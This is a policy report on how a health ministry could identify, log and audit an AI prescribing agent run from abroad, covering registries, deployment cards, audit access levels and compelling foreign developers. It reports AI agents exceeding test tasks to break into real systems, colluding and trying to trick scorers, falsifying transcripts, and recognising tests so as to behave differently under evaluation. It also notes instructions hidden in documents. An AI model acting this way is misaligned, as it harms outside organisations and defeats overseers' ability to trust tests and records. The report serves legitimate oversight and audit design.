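1. Before an agent does anything that requires identification, it registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to its principal (in the invented case, a clinic).
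2. The registry issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a car's number plate, it means little to a passer-by but lets the registry find the person responsible.
3. The registry also stores an "agent profile". This contains a list of the agent's components (its models, the tests they went through and the company that provides the agent), the name of the principal, what the agent may do and who approved that, and any extra fields that a particular industry needs.
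4. A counterparty, meaning anyone who deals with the agent, chooses how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm that the identifier exists, or query particular fields of the profile.
5. Sensitive data, such as the link between identifier and principal, can stay with a neutral third party. If the agent causes harm, that party discloses some or all of the data under due process of law.

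The tiers keep routine transactions quick and private. A pharmacy that receives a prescription renewal at an unchanged dose might confirm only that the identifier is valid. For a dose increase, it could also check that the agent has authority to change doses. Hadfield and colleagues note that identification rules for people already work similarly, since people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

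The design requires no new law or public body, because existing and proposed standards already support its main functions. But an identifier's usefulness depends on how well the registry checks who is registering. If anyone can register under the name of a company that exists only on paper, due process will eventually reveal little more than that company's name.

In identity standards, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same user, so that counterparties cannot combine their records on that user. If registries apply this idea to agents, a clinic and a pharmacy in A will hold different identifiers for the same agent, and the ministry will need the registry's help to link the two identifiers.

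### Tracing an agent when the registry is abroad

Suppose the ministry investigates why the patients fainted and finds that 40 of the raised doses came with an identifier that is not on its list of authorised agents. A registry in country E issued the identifier.

The trace can fail in the pharmacy if the ordering software discarded the identifier after checking it, or never had a field for it, because the ministry then has nothing to look up. If the pharmacies did store it, the ministry can check with the registry whether it is genuine and read any open parts of the profile, which might take seconds. The registry might show that the identifier is valid and that the agent uses a model from C and is allowed to "recommend doses". However, the profile contains what somebody entered at registration, which may be wrong or out of date.

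Next, the ministry asks whom the agent was acting for, and the registry refuses because it has promised to disclose names only under due process. The proposal does not specify which country's process counts. An order from a court in A does not bind a registry in E, so A has to ask E's authorities for help, and they will apply E's law. They may want proof that the agent caused the harm, which the ministry cannot get without the registry's records. If the registry keeps its sensitive data with a third party in yet another country, A may have to start again there, and the whole process can take months.

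B's agent had begun passing difficult cases to a dosing sub-agent from another supplier. After months of trying, the ministry learns from the registry that the sub-agent was ultimately acting for a nearby clinic in A. But the ministry needed the name of the supplier, which is in the profile's list of components. By the time it finds the supplier, the supplier may have deleted its logs.

The ministry can prevent most of this when it authorises the agent. It can require B to submit each sub-agent's identifier and supplier before using that sub-agent. Pharmacies can then reject orders with any other identifier, which would have stopped all 40 doses. The ministry can also accept only registries that make the supplier's name an open field and have a representative in A who will answer orders from A's courts. When something goes wrong, the ministry should ask the registry and B on the first day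 to preserve their records, since a company may agree to keep data long before it agrees to hand them over.

### Reports on behaviour after release

Hadfield and colleagues also propose "model deployment cards", in which AI companies would regularly report how their models behave in use. Developers already publish model cards, but these are based mainly on tests before release, which tend to miss rare behaviour. One part of a deployment card would cover use outside the company, with figures on misuse, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and the model's reliability and honesty towards users. The other part would cover use inside the company, including how often agents tried to escape their restrictions, cheated on tasks or colluded with each other. Companies could publish a card after each financial quarter and reserve some figures for auditors or regulators.

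According to the proposal, if one developer publishes such a card, others will come under pressure to follow, and the work would be modest because developers already have most of the data. But a company that chooses its own figures can choose flattering ones. Twelve successful attacks could be good or bad news depending on how many people tried, so each count needs a total beside it.

Quarterly figures may also be too coarse for models that change quickly. If C releases a version on 1 February and replaces it on 1 June, the first quarter's card will also cover the previous version, and the second quarter's card will also cover the next one. Neither card will show figures for that version alone unless C breaks them down by version.

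The card would also cover C's model across all its uses, so a problem with blood-pressure doses would not show in the averages. The ministry could instead ask B for a monthly card on the prescribing agent itself. This card could list the number of renewals and dose changes, the share of cases the agent passed to a physician, the orders that pharmacies rejected, and the date of every change to the model or instructions. If the share passed to physicians fell from 28% to 15% in the week after an update, the ministry would have a reason to open the logs even if no patient had fainted.

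### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

By default, the firm in B holds the most detailed logs, and it also has the most to lose if they reveal a mistake. Chan and colleagues suggest that the providers of the tools an agent uses should keep logs as well. In the invented case, these are A's own clinics and pharmacies. Their records will be less detailed, because a pharmacy receives an order but not the steps that led to it. But the records are in A, under A's law, and B cannot alter them. They also provide a check on B, because every order a pharmacy received from the agent should also appear in B's log.

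The ministry can detect later changes to B's logs without receiving any patient data. Each night, B's software would compute a short code, known as a hash, from the day's log and send only the code to the ministry. If anyone then changed even one character of the log, it would no longer match the code. This method can't show that an entry was true when B's software wrote it, but it does stop B from altering earlier logs without being detected once an investigation begins.

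Chan and colleagues point out that logs may have to be kept long after an agent stops running, because harm may appear later and a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory. They do not say how long. Once its postponed duties apply, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That may be too short for a prescribing agent. If five months pass before patients start fainting, the ministry needs two more to connect this with the agent, and an order against a foreign company takes another six, the logs have to be kept for 13 months. Under a six-month rule, B could delete the record of the first raised doses a month before anyone suspected the agent.

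Kidney damage may take years to appear, but keeping full logs of every session for that long would create a large store of medical data for attackers to steal. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full logs for perhaps 18 months and then reduce them to the dose, the date, the version of the agent and the rule it applied. B would keep that short record for as long as A's clinics keep the patient's file.

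### Matching records from several organisations

To reconstruct one bad dose, an investigator may have to combine a clinic's chart, B's log, C's record of the model's output, a sub-agent's log and the pharmacy's order. Matching these records by time alone is unreliable. Suppose the agent sends 5,000 orders in an eight-hour day, or about ten a minute, and the pharmacy's clock may be up to a minute ahead of or behind B's. About 21 entries in B's log could then match any one pharmacy order. If a fifth of these are for the same medicine and dose, four candidates remain. The patient's name would identify the right entry, but it is the first thing B should remove before sharing a log.

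A random reference number would solve this. The clinic's system creates one when a renewal falls due, and every organisation that handles the case copies it into its own record. The investigator can then join the records without seeing a name, and only the clinic can link the number to a patient. However, every organisation has to adopt the scheme, and if a single sub-agent fails to pass the number on, the investigator can't use it to join later records to earlier ones.

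Surapani and colleagues distinguish two histories that such records should preserve. The history of authority runs from the patient and the clinic through B and its agent to the sub-agent and the pharmacy, and shows whether each party had the right to pass on the task. The history of information shows where the content that led to the action came from. If someone hid an instruction in a referral letter, the chain of authority will look normal, and the investigator can trace the action to the letter only through the history of information.

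Somebody must be able to impose the common format. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may follow agreed rules, or, on the open internet, there may be no common authority at all. They conclude that each step leaves the deploying organisation less able to apply controls, and they list standards for agent identity among the gaps. A health service has several organisations, but the ministry can set rules for all of them. It can make the reference number a condition of connecting to A's pharmacies, whereas nobody can set such a condition for agents that meet on the open internet.

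### Public or private registries

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan expects private companies to build most of the systems that agents need. Customers want agents they can control, and websites want to tell useful agents from malicious ones, so companies can make money by meeting both needs. Companies have less incentive to address risks that nobody considers when choosing a product, such as the risk that one hidden instruction could hijack many companies' agents at once. The only gap Chan finds that clearly requires a government is access to the systems that verify official identity documents. Otherwise, Chan thinks governments should monitor whether private systems are secure, fair to all agents and compatible with each other, and intervene if they aren't.

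Governments may also be bad at building registries. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, acknowledged that the US government has no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents across its agencies. And people may avoid a state registry because they fear surveillance.

A private registry whose owner also sells agents could favour its owner's agents or make it hard for customers to move elsewhere, though Chan sees no evidence of this yet. A private registry could also go bankrupt and lose the records that link years of actions to the people responsible. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry that ties every AI system to one or more identified legal persons, so that it is clear who is legally responsible for an agent.

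The right choice depends on what the agent does. A's government probably already keeps a register of physicians, and a similar register of agents authorised to prescribe would be short. Each entry would need the agent's identifier, its deployer and suppliers, its permitted tasks, a night-time phone number and the key pharmacies use to check its signature. The ministry already collects most of this before authorising an agent. With the register, it would not have to ask a court in E who supplies an agent it has authorised.

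The case for a state register is much weaker for the millions of agents that book trains or compare prices. Many exist for seconds, the harm they can do is usually small, and a complete list of the people they act for would show the government what its citizens delegate and to whom. Private registries suit these agents better, provided the law requires the registries to verify who registers, comply with court orders and hand over their records if they close. If each country creates its own public register, B will have to file in all of them, so governments should at least agree on a common format.

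### Evasion, privacy and volume

An agent built to do harm will not volunteer an identifier, but Chan and colleagues say that the organisations whose services agents need can refuse to deal with unidentified ones. This works well where a few gatekeepers control something valuable. In A, a malicious agent can ignore the registry, but it cannot obtain tablets unless a pharmacy accepts its order. It might pretend to be human and order through a doctor's account, and NIST concedes that organisations may struggle to tell agents from people when users share their passwords. Pharmacies should therefore demand stronger proof of identity from human prescribers too. Identifiers are much less effective where there are no such gatekeepers. Investigators traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that an attacker who hides the evidence could be much harder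 to find.

Copying is a related problem, because someone can clone an agent, alter it or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to record this ancestry, for agents that exist "for 20 milliseconds or 20 years", but they do not explain how a registry would learn of a copy that nobody reports. Attaching authority to the credential rather than to the software would partly solve the problem. B's servers could issue a fresh credential for each order, which would work only with a key that never leaves B's hardware. A stolen copy of the agent could then still produce text, but it could not send an order that A's pharmacies would accept.

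Agents that people run on their own computers are harder to monitor. Chan and colleagues note that companies that rent out computing power could spot very large deployments and ask the customer what visibility measures are in place. These companies would not notice a clinic running a small downloaded model on a laptop. If that model gave a doctor bad advice, the ministry would have to rely on the doctor, who remains responsible for the prescription, to catch the mistake.

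The privacy objection is serious because a log of what the agent did for a patient is in effect a medical record. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records anyone can see and how much detail they show. For routine oversight, the ministry could receive monthly totals. To investigate a pattern, it could receive records without names. It would get names only for specific patients, and only after an independent person had approved the request. Adding a little random noise to the totals would protect patients further, because nobody could tell whether a particular patient was included. This works for common events but not for rare ones, since noise of about five in either direction would hide three dangerous doses.

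B may also argue that the law prevents it from sending logs across a border. This argument has limits, because the agent runs in D and needs charts from A to work, so the patients' data have already left A. If A's law allowed that, the ministry can require B to return the same data as a condition of authorisation. The argument is stronger where B's logs mix data on A's patients with data on patients from other countries, or include details about B's own staff. B can avoid this problem by storing A's logs separately from the start, preferably on a server in A. Where data cannot move, the ministry can give B a search program to run in D, and B can return only the result, such as the number of patients over 80 whose dose the agent raised twice in three months.

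Even lawful records give power to whoever holds them. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use agents' logs to watch its citizens, and that because a handful of companies supply most of the world's rented computing power, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If useful services accepted only agents from certified companies, people would also have to use those companies, whatever their practices. The paper's suggested remedies include requiring identifiers only for risky services and offering free certification, like that of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites. Another is to leave unregistered agents legal but let courts consider missing safeguards when deciding who pays for damage. The simplest protection for A is to collect little. The ministry needs logs about prescriptions but has no reason to keep a record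 of everything patients ask their personal assistants.

Finally, the logs are too long for a ministry to read in full. If the agent handles 5,000 renewals a day and each leaves 15 log entries, the ministry has 75,000 entries to read daily. A reviewer who takes ten seconds per entry and reads for six hours a day can read 2,160, so the ministry would need 35 reviewers. Suppose monitoring software catches 80% of wrong doses and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct ones, and that 0.1% of doses are wrong. On an average day, it would flag four of the five wrong doses and about 50 correct ones. One person taking five minutes per alert could check them all in four and a half hours.

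The reviewer will find a real error in only about one in 13 alerts, and may start dismissing them by reflex. NIST describes the same effect in people who get too many approval requests and end up clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. The ministry can measure this by planting fake errors among the alerts and counting how many the reviewer catches. It also needs to check a random sample of the doses that raised no alert, because the fifth wrong dose is among them.

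## What each level of testing and audit access reveals

Logs cover only what has already happened, so if no patient has yet argued with the agent about a dose, the ministry cannot learn from them how the agent would respond. Somebody has to test that situation or examine how the agent works. What they can learn depends on their audit access, meaning the right or permission to test an agent, inspect its records, code or model, or question the staff who work on it.

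The agent is allowed to raise a dose by at most one step a month. Suppose the ministry wants to know only whether it keeps to that limit when a patient presses for more, for example by insisting that a doctor has already agreed to it.

### Five kinds of access and one question

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the examiner can observe the system's internal workings. Outside-the-box access adds background information about the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes grey-box access, in which an investigator has the logs, instructions and tool records but not the model. For an agent, it helps to split grey-box access in two, because the logs show what the agent has done,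 while its instructions and tools show what it can do.

| Access | Who can grant it | What an examiner could establish about the dose limit | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the finished agent | Deployer in B, or a clinic in A with a test account | Whether the agent broke the limit in the conversations tried, and roughly how often | Why it did so, and what happens in other conversations |
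| Logs and reasoning traces | Deployer in B; developer in C for some traces | Whether it broke the limit, or tried to, with real patients | Whether the written reasoning is the real cause |
| Instructions and tools | Deployer in B | Whether software blocks an excessive dose, or the model merely has an instruction not to order one | How often the model would ignore the instruction |
| Model internals | Developer in C | Whether good behaviour depends on the model recognising a test | How the agent will dose a particular patient |
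| Documents and staff | Both companies | Whether anyone already knew of failures, and who can change the limit | How the current version behaves |

The ministry can test the finished agent with almost no help. An examiner invents a patient in a clinic's test account, plays that patient in a conversation with the agent, has the resulting order sent to a dummy pharmacy, and checks it against the limit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and lets auditors use one standard procedure for many systems. The ministry could use the same 300 conversations to test B's agent and a competitor's.

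But the 300 conversations should all be different. Suppose 5% of the ways a patient might press the agent would make it break the limit every time. An examiner who writes 20 scripts and runs each one 15 times has a 64% chance of including at least one such script, and the repeats don't raise that chance. With 300 different scripts, the chance is almost 100%.

An examiner who can read the logs will also find near misses, such as double doses that the agent ordered and B's software rejected. From the outside, that agent looks the same as one that never attempts a double dose. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning trace might show that the agent treated the patient's story as a doctor's instruction. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), three of four vendors expose such traces or summaries of them. The trace may not reflect the computation that produced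 the order, which is partly why two people who rated the technique for the paper disagreed about its readiness. An examiner can still treat the trace as a hypothesis and test it. If it mentions the doctor's supposed consent, the examiner can rerun the conversation without that detail and see whether the dose changes.

Access to the instructions and tools can settle the question more firmly than any number of conversations. If B's software compares every order with last month's dose and rejects anything more than one step higher, the model can't exceed the limit by that route, whatever the patient says. An engineer can confirm this by reading the code and sending a few excessive orders through it, but also has to look for other routes, such as two one-step increases in the same week or a sub-agent with its own connection to the pharmacy. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the instructions,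 the ministry still has to estimate how often the model exceeds it.

Only the developer in C can give access to the model's internals. With that access, an examiner can measure the model's internal activity while it deals with the patient, and alter that activity to see what changes. These methods are poor at answering the dosing question directly, because nobody can yet reliably read a rule such as "one step a month" out of a large model. They are mainly useful for checking whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

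Documents and staff can reveal facts that no test of the current agent would. B's files might show that the agent broke the limit in 12 of 400 internal tests in March, and that an employee then reworded one instruction. An interview might reveal that the night shift can raise the limit without a second signature. The ministry would still have to run the conversations to find out whether the rewording worked.

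According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident and depends on the company for any deeper access. The ministry can avoid this position by making deeper access a condition of authorisation.

C may instead offer a certificate from its own auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. A ministry that receives a certificate today should therefore assume that the auditor accepted much of the company's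 information without verifying it, and ask which parts.

### Why an agent is harder to test than a model

A tester can give a model a list of questions and mark the answers, but an agent acts over many steps, on systems that change while it works, and may do something different each time it runs.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing this behaviour. Even with 43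 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 11% to 35%. A prescribing test therefore needs repeated runs as well as varied scripts.

The result also depended on the agent's permissions. Without internet access, the same model could not have reached anyone outside the test, and AISI might have recorded 43 harmless runs. If A's examiners test the agent with an account that can only read charts, and the clinics later give it one that can send orders, the examiners will in effect have tested a different agent.

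But realistic permissions make the test dangerous. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. It restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four further cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. A's examiners should make sure that their dummy pharmacy cannot dispense real tablets.

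Short tests can also make an agent look safer than it is over a long task. Agents can now complete some tasks that would take people weeks, according to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents. Suppose the prescribing agent has a 0.2% chance of breaking the limit each time a patient asks for more. A test with one request per patient would rarely catch this, but a patient who asks 30 times has about a 6% chance of succeeding, if the requests are independent. The agent's memory could raise that chance, because the agent might note in the first week that the patient "reports a doctor's consent" and treat this as an established fact in the third.

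Badly built tests can cause misleading behaviour. In one UK AISI evaluation, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. If A's examiners include invented patients who should trigger a stop, they have to check that the test version of the agent can refer those patients to a physician. AISI also treats its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds, because the detection software may miss some.

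A pass or fail result also leaves out useful information. METR rates incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed and one for what it did to conceal this. The ministry could similarly keep separate records of whether the agent exceeded the limit and whether it entered the true dose in the chart. An agent that exceeds the limit but records the true dose is much easier to supervise than one that also falsifies the entry.

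*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) both argue that testing before launch is not enough, and that examiners need to return, with suitable records, once the agent is in use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and exposure may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Exposure here means the number of patients who pressured the agent, so B's software should mark every disputed dose from the first day.

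### An outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a hacking test called ExploitGym when several hundred of them broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they were given and what they found.

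OpenAI agreed to seven questions and decided which dates the investigation would cover. It initially planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's run. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. Over six days in total, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning traces, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

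They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a flaw that ExploitGym's creators estimate affects 30% to 40% of its targets. A record of actions alone would have shown a break-in and suggested theft, but the reasoning traces pointed to a badly built test, which calls for a different remedy.

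The researchers also checked how complete their evidence was. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, but only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the message board, because many transcripts had gaps. The ministry could sample the same way when checking pharmacy orders against B's log. If 100 orders drawn at random all appear in the log, it is unlikely to be missing more than about 3% of orders.

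OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so the researchers could not test whether it would attack again under slightly different conditions. They also could not be certain that the records were intact, because more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples they found were small and obvious trials. They found no transcripts that had been successfully altered after being stored, but could not rule this out. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate.

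The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants more than this for a full investigation, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and automated searches of the training data. The ministry can secure part of this in advance by requiring C to keep each replaced version of its model in working order for as long as B keeps the full logs. Otherwise, by the time the ministry connects the patients' fainting with the agent, it may be impossible to run the version that treated them.

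### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies fear that an audit will leak their methods or help a thief steal their model. OpenAI dealt with this by reserving the right to remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30. Two versions of a report are a reasonable compromise for a ministry if it receives the full one. Brundage and colleagues recommend public summaries, with unredacted reports for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. They suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

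To test a model it is not allowed to see, the ministry can use the same method it uses to search logs that cannot leave D. Its examiner writes a program that presents 1,000 invented patients to the model, and C runs it and returns only the number of broken limits. C would see the test cases, however, and could train the model on them, so the examiner should use a new set for each test. The examiner also has to check that B's agent uses this model. C could compute a hash of the model's file, but a matching hash would not prove that B's agent was running that file. It is better to run the same cases through the finished agent as well, and investigate if the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain.

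Brundage and colleagues also mention using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The OpenAI investigation is a reason to be cautious about this. Its researchers used AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and found that the analysing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious.

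The companies' security concerns are most serious for the model's internals, because the theft of a model can't be undone. Answering the dosing question requires little access to the internals. If the ministry asks only for the access each question needs, starting with B's code for checking orders, it will have fewer arguments with C about security.

### Paying auditors and finding the skills

An auditor whom B chooses and pays has a reason to please B. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. They also call for other ways of paying auditors and for an oversight body like the one that supervises company auditors in the United States.

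An evaluator that takes no fee from a company still depends on it for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Some commenters on the forum LessWrong were harsher. One argued that nobody should call a report independent when the company could redact it and refuse access next time. Another replied that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice when their access proved insufficient.

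Both readers have a point, and the ministry can take control of the audit away from the company and still keep its cooperation. It can collect a fee from B with the application, choose the auditor itself, and write the auditor's access into the authorisation. The auditor would report to the ministry, and B could correct factual errors but not veto findings. As with disclosure, this is easier to arrange with B than with C.

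Money does not solve the shortage of people. Many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would have read about three million tokens, possibly a single transcript. So the researchers had to rely on AI, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. It missed a large amount of data in one draft chart, and another time it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

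Companies have similar trouble searching their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents. The agent missed one, which staff found in August among transcripts they were assembling for METR. A second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review by an AI model and found no other case as serious. An outside request can evidently improve a company's own search before the outsider has read anything.

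A prescribing agent's records are far shorter, and most of the work does not need AI specialists. Pharmacists can write the invented patients, a software engineer can check the order limits, and a statistician can decide how many conversations to run. For the work that does need specialists, Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms subcontract or form consortia, and that the field set up an accreditation programme. A small ministry could also borrow examiners from a larger country's institute. If the ministry uses AI to sort the logs, it should choose a model from a company other than C.

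### Agents that recognise a test

The results of black-box audits are no longer guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, because recent models often recognise when somebody is testing them. In 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* could still describe that match as guaranteed. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026). AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes more generally that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening,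 some of them faster than AISI expected.

A model can think it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the ministry needs to know whether this awareness changes the dose. Anthropic looked for such an effect in Mythos 5.2's internals and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

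Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to the model's internals. This access lets them look for awareness that never appears in the reasoning trace, and alter the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research expects that governments may soon struggle to verify strong claims about safety without it. But access alone may not be enough. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report for which AISI interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed about how much a model's behaviour in scenarios designed to tempt it can reveal.

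A bad test result is informative even if the model thought it was being tested. After the July incident, AISI ran simulated versions of the test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) advises against excusing the attacks for that reason, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. By the same reasoning, if the prescribing agent doubles a dose for an invented patient, the ministry should count it as a failure even if the agent wrote "this is probably a test" in its trace.

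A clean test result is harder to interpret, but the ministry can check it against ordinary use. Suppose the agent breaks the limit in none of 1,000 test conversations, but in six of 1,000 real ones in which a patient pressed for more. If it behaved the same way in both, the chance that all six would fall among the real patients is about one in 64. Real patients may argue better than examiners, so the ministry should next turn those six conversations into test scripts and run each one many times. If the agent then keeps to the limit every time, the ministry has good reason to suspect that it treats tests differently, and should leave dose changes to physicians until C lets an examiner look inside the model.

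## Obtaining information from a provider in another country

The developer in C may refuse to let an examiner look inside its model, or may not reply to the ministry. Whether a government can make it answer depends on which government is asking. The United States, where several of the largest developers are based, mostly asks them to give access voluntarily before release. The European Union allows the same companies' products on its market and has a statute under which it can demand information. Country A has no such statute, and the developer is not based there.

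| Legal position | Example | What the government can obtain | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government relying on voluntary access | United States | Early access to models that developers choose to submit | No penalty under the scheme, though other laws may apply |
| Host government with statutory powers | European Union | Documents, access to the model, corrective measures | Fines and, in the extreme case, removal from the market |
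| Host government with neither | Country A | Whatever a contract, market access or a partner government can secure | The deployer may lose payments or its authorisation |

### Voluntary access in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order also directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under that framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model early. Because the order sets no minimum period of access, a developer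 could offer three days. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework. It is unclear whether they did, and the order does not require them to publish it. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers did not take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that earlier agreements, which gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, did not include all the leading companies or provide for public transparency about the tests.

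A voluntary scheme can start without a new law, and a company may speak more freely to officials who can't fine it. But an identical scheme run by C's government would be of little use to A's ministry. Officials in C would test whether the model can break into computers, which reveals almost nothing about how it doses elderly patients. The confidentiality terms in the order would also make it hard for them to share what they learned.

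The US government has compulsory powers, which it tends to use once something has gone wrong. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Axios, reports that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents, about safety incidents. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. If C's government gave such an order about the model behind the prescribing agent, the agent could stop working overnight, and A's ministry might first hear of it from its clinics. The ministry should therefore ask B how the clinics would handle renewals without the agent.

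### Which governments got to see Mythos

In spring 2026, the EU had no power to compel access either. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and had not released it to the general public. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises developers of general-purpose models, held talks with Anthropic but got no access. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to help European institutions and infrastructure defend themselves.

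By June, Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The companies had thus decided which European body would see which model, when, and for what purpose. A supervisor needs to know how the developer tests the model and how often it has misbehaved, and an agency does not learn this by using the model to find security flaws in its own networks.

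Anthropic had some reason to be careful, because every government that receives a dangerous hacking tool is another place from which someone could steal it. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about sensitive model details in US federal systems. The delay may not have done much harm. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told a parliamentary committee that such models did not mean doomsday for security, and that companies were already using less sophisticated models to patch their systems.

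A small country would have waited longer than the EU did. But A's ministry wants test results on blood-pressure doses, which are useless to a hacker, so C has a much weaker security argument for refusing.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including those used in agents (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is established. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the office's powers in the order in which it would normally use them.

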